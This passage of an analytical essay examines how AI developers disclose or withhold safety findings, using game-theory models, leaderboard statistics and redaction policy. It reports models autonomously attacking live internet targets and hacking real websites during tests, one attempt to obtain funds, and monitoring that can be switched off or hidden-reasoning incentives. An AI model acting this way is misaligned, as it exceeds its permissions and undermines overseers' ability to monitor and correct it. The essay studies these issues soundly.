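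If so, Anthropic gave up much less revenue than its admirers thought. The terms of the June release are consistent with this. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions after about two weeks and restore it once the company had enough capacity. Because a cheaper model and better safeguards arrived together, the release alone can't show which one Anthropic had been waiting for.

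But a shortage of computing power doesn't explain all the restrictions. A company with too little capacity can raise its price or limit each customer's use, as Anthropic did in June. It doesn't need to restrict customers to defensive security work. The clearest evidence is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model at the same price, yet anyone could buy the one with full safeguards, while only approved organizations could buy the other. Three months later, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same division between their successors. Cost can't explain this division, so by June at least, Anthropic was acting on a concern about misuse. In April, it may have had both reasons.

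Understanding AI also suggests that Anthropic wanted to protect its lead, since competitors learn from every model they can use. Fable 5's safeguards partly fit this explanation, because they block attempts to copy the model as well as requests for help with attacks. The explanation is less convincing for Glasswing, because its partners included Google and Microsoft.

### Whether a later release refutes the claim

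In April, Anthropic called a model too dangerous to release, but said it hoped to release models of this ability once it had better safeguards. In June, it began selling a similar model with new safeguards. The release is consistent with what Anthropic said in April, but it is weak evidence that the danger was real, because a company that had exaggerated the danger and wanted to start selling would be expected to do the same.

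Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere developer has a 50% chance of releasing a comparable model with safeguards within three months, and an insincere one has an 80% chance. An outsider who began with even odds that the developer was sincere should lower that probability to about 38% after the release. Suppose also that, after such a release, 90% of sincere developers and 30% of insincere ones would keep the version without safeguards restricted. If the developer does this, the probability of sincerity rises to about 65%. An insincere developer that cared about its image might keep the restriction more often than this, which would make it weaker evidence of sincerity.

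The outsider should also ask what changed between the warning and the release. Glasswing was meant partly to give defenders time to repair their software, but by late May maintainers had fixed only about a seventh of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended mainly on the classifiers. If someone had found an easy way around them, the release would have been reckless, but the earlier warning could still have been right.

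OpenAI's release of Astra in September didn't contradict its designation of the model as Critical. "Critical" describes what a model could do without safeguards, and OpenAI's framework allows the company to release a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI never said that Astra would be too dangerous to release.

The GPT-2 case comes closest to refuting a claim of danger. OpenAI published the full model for anyone to download, without safeguards, and had still found no strong evidence of misuse. But other groups had already copied the model, so the release added less risk than it would have in February. Anthropic and OpenAI have not tested their recent models this way, since they released Fable 5 and Astra only with safeguards. Anthropic predicted in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. If one of them releases such a model without safeguards,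 the damage that follows will be better evidence about the April warning than anything Anthropic has published.

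## What rivals learn from a safety warning

When a developer proves that its model is dangerous, it also shows competitors that it was able to build such a model. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software companies knew they had flaws to fix, and other AI developers knew they might be behind. Because a public warning reaches both groups, even a developer that wants to help defenders may have a reason to stay silent.

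### A company with investors and a competitor

In Wagenhofer's 1990 model, good news pleases investors but can provoke an opponent, such as a competitor. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) restates and extends the model.

Suppose a company is worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and can prove its value for free. The competitor attacks if it believes the value is 70 or more, and an attack costs the company 50. In one possible outcome, investors value a silent company at 40:

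- Companies worth less than 40 stay silent, because proof would lower their valuation.
- Companies worth 40 to 70 disclose, and the competitor leaves them alone.
- Companies worth 70 to 90 stay silent. One worth 80 would be left with only 30 after an attack.
- Companies worth more than 90 disclose and accept the attack, which still leaves them with more than 40.

The silent companies are worth 40 on average, so investors value them correctly as a group and the competitor has no reason to attack. But outsiders can't tell a silent company worth 20 from one worth 80. If being attacked cost a company about 53 or more, even one worth 100 could do better by staying silent.

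Full disclosure is also possible in this example, because if investors assume that a silent company is worthless, no company gains by staying silent. Suijs shows that even a small fixed cost of disclosure, like Verrecchia's, rules this out.

In Wagenhofer's model, investors and the competitor both learn the company's value. A safety warning is more complicated because defenders want to know about the hazard, while a competitor also wants to know how far ahead the sender is.

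### Why advanced laboratories warn less often

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this problem with two laboratories. One of them tests its model and may find evidence of a dangerous capability. It can publish the evidence or stay silent, but it can't fake evidence. It also knows whether it is "advanced", meaning it has reached a technical milestone and has a lead that its rival could still close. Publishing takes money or effort, such as paying for outside checks or removing details that attackers could use, and only the laboratory that ran the tests knows how much.

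If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders fix the problem. The rival sees only whether the laboratory published one, and then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up its next research effort.

The warning proves the hazard without revealing how advanced the sender is. But the rival can guess, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. In Ding's numerical example, 20% of projects produce evidence of a hazard. Of those, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of the rest. Before hearing anything, the rival therefore puts the chance that the sender is advanced at 22%.

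A warning makes rushing look riskier to the rival, because an accident would hurt the rival too, but it also gives the rival a reason to speed up, because catching up is worth more if the sender is ahead. With Ding's payoffs, the rival gains by speeding up only if there is at least a 60% chance that the sender is advanced.

The sender publishes if

cost of reporting < return from reporting − chance that the rival speeds up × loss if it does

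In the example, the return is 4 and the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 because it has a lead to protect, and any other laboratory loses 1.

If the rival never reacted, a third of the advanced laboratories with evidence would publish, as would a third of the others. Then 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, so the rival would want to react. If the rival always reacted, advanced laboratories would publish only when the cost was below 1, and the others when it was below 3. Then 44% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, too few to make reacting worthwhile.

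The only stable outcome in which anyone warns lies between these two. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Among laboratories with evidence, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others publish it. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced laboratories, so the rival gains nothing by reacting more or less often. Given the same evidence, a laboratory whose reporting cost is 3 publishes only if it isn't advanced.

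An outsider who sees a warning should therefore raise the probability that the sender is advanced from 22% to 60%. If laboratories published all their evidence of hazards, the right figure would be 70%. By the same numbers, silence is only slightly reassuring, lowering the probability that a laboratory has evidence of a hazard from 20% to about 16%. About 73% of the laboratories that hide such evidence are advanced, compared with 60% of those that warn.

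### What happens when warnings earn a reward

The return of 4 has two parts. The sender gains 0.75 because defenders make an accident less likely, and an accident would hurt the sender too. The other 3.25 is an outside reward, such as a subsidy, legal protection or good publicity. Ding varies this reward and calculates how the warnings change the overall chance of an accident, which is 3.6% if nobody can warn. The table gives results for four levels of reward, some of them calculated from Ding's equations.

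| Outside reward | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

When the reward is higher, more laboratories warn, including advanced ones that would otherwise have stayed silent. If the rival's behavior didn't change, more than 60% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories. So the rival speeds up more often, which discourages enough advanced laboratories from warning to bring the share back to 60%. An official who checked only whether the warnings were accurate and what kind of laboratory sent them would see only the number of warnings change, and could miss the faster race.

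When there is a hazard, the defenders' response to a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival speeding up raises it by 4. Warnings therefore make an accident less likely as long as the rival speeds up after fewer than 75% of them. With the best reward in this example, 1.725, warnings do nearly twice as much good as they do without a reward. With the largest reward in the table, they do more harm than good.

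In Ding's model, warnings that earn no reward always lower accident risk. The sender's only gain is a lower chance of an accident, but it pays the reporting cost and may lose some of its lead, so it wouldn't publish if it expected a faster race following the warning to add more risk than the defenders removed.

That guarantee probably doesn't cover the best-known warnings about AI. Anthropic could expect publicity and customers from Mythos Preview, so its willingness to publish doesn't show that the warning made the world safer. The guarantee can also fail if a warning protects the developer's own customers while the faster race endangers other people.

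Even the best reward lowers the risk only from 3.6% to about 3.56%, partly because most laboratories with evidence still say nothing. When the total return is 1 or less, as it is without a reward, another possible outcome is that nobody warns, because every laboratory expects the rival to treat a warning as proof of a lead. Ding considers this outcome fragile. A laboratory that isn't advanced loses less from a faster rival, so it has more reason to warn, and the rival should realize this.

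### Telling defenders in confidence

A laboratory could instead tell defenders about the hazard without telling its rival. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues' *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a channel for doing this in the United States. A government coordinator would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass the important ones to agencies and companies that could respond, giving them as much time as possible before the news became public.

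Ding adds a confidential channel to the example with the 3.25 reward. A confidential report earns the same reward as a public warning but reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers accident risk by 2 points instead of 3. Laboratories can still warn publicly.

The chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning falls from 61% to about 8%. A public warning is now worth only 0.25 more to the sender than a confidential report, and an advanced laboratory loses 3 if the rival speeds up, so it will publish only if the chance of that is at most 0.25 ÷ 3, or 8.3%. If the rival sped up more often, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Only laboratories with no lead would still issue public warnings, and the rival would have no reason to react to them.

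About a third of the advanced laboratories that report now do so confidentially. Reporting also rises to 31% among advanced laboratories with evidence and 33% among the others. Together, these changes reduce accident risk by 0.159 points, more than six times as much as public warnings alone.

Keeping the report from the rival may be hard in practice. Ding treats the defenders and the rival as separate parties, but Project Glasswing's partners included Google, which also builds frontier models. Leaks are also common in the industry, and both xAI and Anthropic have had them.

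Secrecy can also make it harder for laboratories to trust each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology and would both lose their profits in a disaster. If the risk is high enough, each may hold back as long as the other does. But if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its competitor responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. A confidential report about a hazard could have this effect if it leaves competitors unsure what the laboratory can do, though it doesn't have to hide the laboratory's other capabilities.

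Competitors may also overestimate each other's abilities. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) warn that a competitor who does so may invest too much in its own capabilities and so increase the risk. The rival in Ding's model doesn't make this mistake, because it knows how often laboratories of each kind warn.

### How real warnings differ

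In Ding's model, a warning does not directly reveal the sender's progress. But Anthropic published benchmark results alongside its warning about Mythos Preview, so competitors could see much of its progress. If every warning revealed whether the sender was advanced, the rival would speed up after every warning from an advanced laboratory and ignore the rest. With a return of 4, only 8% of advanced laboratories with evidence would then warn, compared with 33% of less advanced ones with evidence. Anthropic published anyway, which suggests that it expected a large benefit from the announcement or thought competitors would catch up soon whatever it did.

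Ding's sender also has only one rival. Anthropic has several, including ByteDance, which was reportedly developing a model to compete with Mythos by August (Semafor, *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US*, 2026). In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that adding laboratories makes each one race harder, even when all of them would suffer in a catastrophe. A warning could therefore hurt the sender more when it has more rivals, although Gan doesn't model warnings.

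Gan also finds that the race would slow if every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. But when a laboratory publishes a warning, competitors learn that they may be behind without learning how to catch up.

The rival's response also depends on how much it fears an accident. In Ding's example, a rival that expected to lose nothing in an accident would speed up even without a warning. A rival may expect to lose little from some hazards. If criminals used one company's model to attack hospitals, for example, a competitor might expect the victims and that company to suffer most of the damage.

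There is little direct evidence that the Mythos warning made anyone speed up. One week later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive security work. Willison (2026) described it as OpenAI's answer to Mythos in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*. But it was a variant of an existing model, and the access program that OpenAI expanded with it had started in February. Giving defenders more access is also different from rushing the next frontier model. Ding notes that showing a warning caused a race would require comparing what the competitor did with its existing schedule.

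OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, prompted by a rumor, is a clearer case of a developer reacting to a competitor's apparent progress. But the rumor was about mathematics and involved no proven hazard that might have made OpenAI more cautious.

### When the lead is too large to close

Ding's results depend on the rival being able to catch up. If it can't, news of the sender's progress discourages the rival, and the incentives reverse. An advanced laboratory then benefits from being known as advanced, so it has more reason to warn than a laboratory with no lead, and its warning becomes a stronger sign that it is ahead.

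*Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) found that drug companies invested less in a therapeutic area after a strong competitor disclosed the start of an early trial there, but more after a weak competitor did. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) concludes that a company gains from revealing a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival hasn't already revealed one.

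Anthropic's lead in AI hacking ability was small enough to close. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that in June, 11 weeks after Anthropic's warning, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws. One benchmark isn't enough to establish who was ahead overall, but OpenAI clearly had a reason to keep competing.

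In Chinese commentary from April, collected in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, one writer argued that only public disclosure of the threat could prompt people to defend against it. Founder Park, a publication for company founders, was pessimistic about the prospects of open laboratories with weaker models. The warning might have discouraged competitors who shared that pessimism instead of prompting them to speed up.

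### Giving defenders a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines when a laboratory should release a model that helps both attackers and defenders. The laboratory can release the model to everyone, give defenders early access, or withhold it from both. Defenders need longer to use it well because they must build and test a repair, then wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working attack. Neither releasing the model to both at once nor withholding it from both removes that disadvantage. Early access gives defenders a better model than the attackers have.

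Early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on which new model the laboratory was releasing. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was about 168 days. This figure is rough because a panel of AI-generated experts estimated the models' abilities and the researchers chose the penalty for delay.

Outsiders can use these results as one test of a developer's claim that it is withholding a model to protect software. A developer with that aim should want defenders to have access, as they did in Project Glasswing. The claim is less convincing if nobody outside the company has access. But under Ding's model, a developer that appears to give no access may be secretly helping defenders to avoid provoking a rival.

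Landolt and colleagues leave out competing laboratories and assume that everyone can see what attackers and defenders are doing, so nobody in their model learns anything from a decision to release or withhold. A competitor could also shorten the useful head start. OpenAI passed Mythos 5 on CyberGym less than halfway through the 168 days. If any company released a comparable model to everyone without safeguards, attackers would no longer have to wait for Anthropic's.

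## Withheld evaluation results

Once a developer releases a model, customers try it at once and independent groups rerun the standard benchmarks, so the developer gains little by leaving a coding or mathematics score out of its system card. An omission from the card is therefore more likely to concern the model's hazards or the developer's testing than the model's general ability.

Hazards are harder to measure from outside, partly because a public model's safeguards hide what it could do without them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards removed and with access to the internet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the results, describes one challenge that the institute ran 122 times on several models. In 10 of those runs, a model acted on its own against real targets on the live internet. Of the 19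 such actions, Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Customers of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, would probably not have discovered this behavior by using it.

### What a missing system card can mean

A developer may release a model without a system card because the hazard tests went badly, it never ran them, or it didn't wait to write up the results. This example uses invented numbers for 100 releases and assumes that a quarter of both tested and untested models are hazardous.

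| What the developer knows at launch | Releases | Releases without a card | Hazardous models among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never ran the hazard tests | 40 | 36 | 9 |
| It ran them and found a hazard | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| It ran them and found none | 45 | 9 | 0 |

A missing card raises the probability that the model is hazardous from 25% to 33%, since 18 of the 54 models without cards are hazardous. The probability that the developer is hiding a bad result rises only from 15% to 17%, while the probability that nobody ran the tests rises from 40% to 67%. An outsider would therefore have better grounds for demanding the tests than for alleging a cover-up.

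If a company always tests, the top row does not apply. That leaves 18 models without a card, 9 of them hazardous, so a missing card raises the probability of a hazard from 25% to 50%. As in Dye's model, silence looks worse when outsiders are sure the company has a result.

### Three releases in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a model card on April 16. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already done safety testing. The card was short and had little information about dangerous abilities. Google disclosed mildly bad news in a fuller technical report in June, almost three months after the launch. The model had not reached any of the critical levels in Google DeepMind's framework, but it had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

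OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card and said it didn't plan one because the model was not at the frontier. Outsiders could partly check that claim two days later, when the company released a stronger reasoning model, o3, with a card. In May OpenAI put some safety scores for GPT-4.1 on a public web page. By then outside researchers had trained GPT-4.1 and its predecessor, GPT-4o, on insecure code and reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often afterward. They didn't need a card to find this, but few outsiders have the skills to run such tests.

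xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9 with impressive benchmark scores and no model card. An adviser to the company said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results until August 20. They showed the model beating human experts on several tests of biological knowledge. The card also described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. The biology scores were probably the most worrying of the late results, although models from other companies had already beaten experts on similar tests.

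Haste seems the best explanation for Google's delay and is a plausible one for xAI's. OpenAI's stated reason was that GPT-4.1 didn't need a card. None of the later documents contained a result that would clearly have stopped a launch, but this is only weakly reassuring because each developer chose what to include.

### Failures the developer hadn't noticed

A gap in evaluation results in 2026 arose partly because the developer, Anthropic, did not know what had happened in its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. According to thezvi, Anthropic didn't notice them until events at OpenAI prompted the review.

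Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, demanded details on August 10, and Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including which models and period the review covered, whether these were the only incidents, and how close one model's attempt to obtain funds had come to succeeding.

Before the review, Anthropic had nothing to disclose because it hadn't looked. Afterwards it must have known which models and dates the review covered, so ignorance can't explain why its answer on that point was incomplete. Legal caution or embarrassment might. It is harder for Anthropic to say whether there were other incidents, because a review can miss some.

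Sometimes evidence is missing because the developer never recorded it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's contractors used its models without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording which requests the filters would have caught. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company later searched the transcripts it still had, from about 133 million exchanges, and found no evidence of worrying misuse. That search helps, but it can't fully replace the missing records.

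### The best of many scores

A published score can also mislead if the developer has withheld its other scores. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows users two anonymous answers, asks which is better and turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

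Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their experiment is easy to judge on its merits. They entered two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Each copy's score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so a 17-point gap between them is normal random variation. If that margin is a 95% confidence interval, the random error in each score has a standard deviation of about 10 points. A company that tests N identical copies and publishes the best score then overstates the model's quality, on average, by about 10 times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

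| Identical copies tested | Expected overstatement (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |

In practice, versions differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing the one with the best score is real. Suppose the versions' true quality has a standard deviation of 20 points and luck has a standard deviation of 10. The best of 27 scores will then be about 45 points above the average version's true quality. Luck accounts for a fifth of the total variance (100 out of 500), so about 9 of those points are luck and 36 are real.

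Testing many versions and choosing the best is therefore a reasonable way to develop a product. The problem is publishing the winning score as if it were the only one. A fresh round of votes would remove most of the 9 points. But Singh and colleagues also point out that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one that customers can use, in which case even the 36 real points may not benefit them. (Their own simulation suggests larger gains, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.)

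Readers could correct for this selection, as Milgrom's buyer does, if they knew how many versions a company had tested, but Chatbot Arena's users didn't know about the 27 versions. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score, including private ones, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

A developer that ran a noisy test of dangerous abilities 27 times and reported only the lowest score would understate the danger as much as reporting only the best of 27 quality scores overstates quality. Outsiders should therefore ask how many times a developer ran such a test, and on which versions of the model.

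### What the transparency audits measured

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclosed about their main models, from training data to effects on society. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

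Part of the fall reflects changes to the index, which added indicators and covered some companies, including xAI, for the first time. But Meta's score dropped by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14, and all three had been in the index the year before. Some disclosures also stopped. For example, AI21 Labs reported its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was still one of the highest scorers.

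Most companies published some results on abilities and risks, but often with too little detail about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without this information, a high score is hard to interpret, because a model trained on the questions can score well without much ability.

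Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. The scores also suggest that customers mostly don't reward small differences in openness. If they did, one of the five should have found it worthwhile to move ahead of the others, as in the unraveling argument.

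A second audit placed xAI near the top, whereas the first had placed it at the bottom. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used an automated system to check the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

The audits measured different things. The index heavily weights training data, computing and the effects of use, which xAI could leave out even if it documented its safety tests. In the Atlas, safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45% of the score. Mamirov and colleagues also included Grok 4.1, a later model than the one xAI had launched without a card. An outsider interested in a particular hazard should look for that result instead of relying on either total. The Atlas found the largest gaps in tests for deception, hallucination and child safety, so a company could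 score well overall and still have left one of these out.

### When every model passes

Sometimes a developer could publish its test results, but readers would learn almost nothing from them. This happens when a test is saturated, meaning that models already score so close to the maximum that a better model can't score noticeably higher.

An invented example shows how much information is lost. Suppose a hazardous model passes a test 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If an outsider thinks a model is equally likely to be hazardous or safe, a pass raises the probability of hazard from 50% to 90%. Now suppose all models improve, so that hazardous ones pass 99% of the time and safe ones 95%. A pass then raises the probability only to 51%.

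Unraveling can't work with such a test, because no likely result would distinguish a developer from its competitors. Readers therefore lose very little when a developer withholds its result. The loss matters most when a developer wants to reassure others that its model lacks a dangerous ability. A low score on a hard enough test is good evidence of this, provided that the model was trying, but developers can no longer offer that evidence when nearly every model passes.

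METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that most of the autonomy tests for Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated AI research were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. By August, according to Axios, the company admitted that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

CoBench, Anthropic's internal test, still showed differences between the company's models, but thezvi notes that it left out the problems Mythos Preview could reliably solve. This made the test harder but also put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, so part of any later model's lead over it may come from how Anthropic chose the problems. Replacing a saturated public test with a private one gives the developer better information, but the results are harder for outsiders to check because the test depends on the company's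 internal work.

When tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the wording of the threshold matters more. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make them. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The new wording is more specific but seems harder to meet, so readers can't assume that "below the threshold" means the same thing before and after the change.

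A developer could also use saturation as an excuse for not looking harder. One way to judge this is to see whether outsiders can still design tests that models fail. They can in cybersecurity, where Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges in September. Designing such tests is probably harder for automated research, because a realistic one may need a large project, a lot of computing and months of work. Some results are missing simply because Anthropic had not put Model 2 through its full set of pre-release tests.

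### What Anthropic removed in August

Publishing full evaluation results can be a mistake. For example, a list of the questions that get past a model's safeguards would help the people those safeguards are meant to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's promise to share its evaluations "with care taken to minimize information hazards" and to protect commercially sensitive information. Both exceptions are reasonable, but together they could cover almost any result a company would rather not publish.

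The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages and leaves out some of the details about how the company monitors its own models. It discloses that the monitoring misses some use by AI agents and that there are simple ways to turn it off, but doesn't explain what those ways are. Anthropic wanted to keep the explanation out of search results and training data, where its future models might learn it. According to thezvi, Mythos 5 and Model 2 did not identify these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones. This supports the company's reason, because publication would have told the models something that they didn't seem to know. (A model that wanted to exploit the weaknesses might also have kept quiet about them.)

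The report also lists ten security controls that protect Anthropic's models from theft. It redacts its caveats about six of them and doesn't identify the six. A thief would want to know which controls were weakest, so safety is also a plausible reason for this redaction. But customers and officials can't tell whether the caveats are minor or serious.

A marked redaction is more informative than an unmarked omission. If a company leaves something out without saying so, readers may not know that it exists, and Dye's model depends on that doubt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to disclosing each redaction in the public version and trying to give a brief reason. Readers then know that the company is withholding something, and the remaining question is how much harm disclosure would do. Even if that harm is real, the redacted passage may be worse news than the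 rest of the report, because a company with a good reason for secrecy can withhold embarrassing facts as well as harmless ones.

### Telling caution from concealment

It helps to ask whether an attacker could use the missing detail. How to switch off a monitor is clearly useful. The overall risk rating, the number of tests and their dates usually are not, so a company that withholds these for safety reasons needs a better explanation. A precise biology score is a more difficult case, because it might help an attacker choose which company's model to use without showing how to build anything.

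Embarrassing material elsewhere in the document is some evidence of good faith. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally let the training process reward or penalize the private reasoning of several models, including in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. This can teach a model to hide its intentions and makes its reasoning less useful to monitors. A company that used redaction mainly to protect its reputation would probably have removed this disclosure. But it could also admit some failures to make readers less suspicious about worse ones. thezvi took the report as modestly good news if the redacted failures were no worse than the published ones, which readers can't check.

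Safety redactions should also become unnecessary over time. Once Anthropic has repaired a weakness in its monitoring, it can usually describe the old weakness without helping anyone evade the monitoring. It could publish a cryptographic hash of the redacted passage now, as it did for unrepaired software flaws, and release the text later. Commercial secrets may stay valuable for much longer, so this works less well for them.

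The best check is an independent reader who has seen the missing text and is free to criticize the decision to remove it. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but thought that Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning in misaligned ways that the tests had missed. METR's conclusion that the risk was low is more credible because it was willing to publish this disagreement too.

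A report can also rely on unpublished evidence even if nothing in it is redacted. When METR reviewed the automated research section of February's report, it had no specific redactions to judge, but it found that the section relied substantially on non-public tests and monitoring. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of an internal review. METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so an outside reviewer may improve a report as well as vouch for it.

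As of August, according to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had not used its power to request an outside review. Anthropic's policy requires such a review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, and in August it concluded that none had. Saturated tests had made that judgment harder for Anthropic, and outsiders had even less evidence with which to check it.

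## Whether audiences draw the inference

Most outsiders will never see a redacted passage or an unpublished test, so they have to infer what the omission means. The unraveling argument assumes that they are suspicious enough to judge correctly. A seller can hide a bad product by saying nothing if people are too trusting, but people who are too suspicious will write off a company that is only protecting a secret.

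### Two ways to misread silence

In the earlier example, quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Suppose that buyers have fixed habits. Trusting buyers assume that a silent seller is average and pay 50, while suspicious buyers assume the worst and pay nothing. Sellers know which kind they face and disclose only if their quality minus the cost of disclosure is more than silence would earn. If disclosure costs 10, a seller facing trusting buyers discloses only if its quality is above 60. Silent sellers then have an average quality of 30, which the buyers overestimate by 20.

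| Cost of disclosure | Trusting buyers overestimate silent sellers by | Suspicious buyers underestimate silent sellers by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 20 |

How suspicious a buyer should be therefore depends on how much disclosure would cost the seller. In this example, trusting a silent seller is a bigger mistake than assuming the worst if disclosure costs less than 25, and a smaller one if it costs more.

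Silence alone doesn't show that buyers are too trusting, because sellers also stay quiet when disclosure is costly. To find out, researchers have to compare what buyers believed about the silent sellers with what those sellers were really like, and only some of the best-known studies do this.

### In the laboratory

In a laboratory, the researcher knows the truth and can ask people what they believe. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple game in which a sender has private information and can reveal it to a receiver or withhold it. The receiver then has to act. The game has no competitors or trade secrets, so a sender has little reason to stay silent unless the news is bad.

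Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act. On average, they correctly expected that receivers wouldn't penalize silence enough to make disclosure worthwhile.

The receivers' choices also matched their stated beliefs, which suggests that they erred because their beliefs were wrong, not because they played carelessly. Many weren't skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. People often don't get that feedback in ordinary life, since someone who trusts a silent seller may never learn what the seller was hiding.

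### Films that critics haven't seen

Film studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, and skipping this step is called cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, found that among 1,303 widely released films, cold opening was associated with 10% to 30% more revenue in American cinemas. Their companion paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), gives the details.

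The full set was 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American theaters between 2000 and 2009. Studios cold opened 163 of them. Critics eventually scored all of these below 67 out of 100, with an average of 30, so anyone who knew that critics hadn't seen a film before its release had good reason to expect a poor one.

If moviegoers had drawn that conclusion, a cold-opened film would have earned about as much as an equally bad film that critics had reviewed. Instead, the estimates put its earnings about 23% higher on the opening weekend and 34% higher in total, after allowing for critics' scores, budget, advertising, stars, genre and the number of theaters.

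Two other findings suggest that people overestimated these films. IMDb users rated cold-opened films about half a point lower out of ten than comparable films, as one would expect if audiences were disappointed. The extra revenue was smaller abroad, especially in Mexico, where films typically opened after the American reviews had come out.

Studios chose which films to hide, though, so something else about those films could explain the revenue. For example, studios might cold open awful films that have wonderful trailers. But they should then spend heavily to show people the trailers, and films with more advertising should earn more. Among cold-opened films, heavier advertising went with lower revenue. No studio cold opened an excellent film, so the data can't show what would happen to one.

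A more serious weakness is that the effect comes mostly from the later years. The extra total revenue was about 47% for 2006 to 2009 but about 13% for 2000 to 2005. The earlier increase was small enough to be due to chance, and it disappeared when Brown and colleagues compared films that had been about equally likely to open cold.

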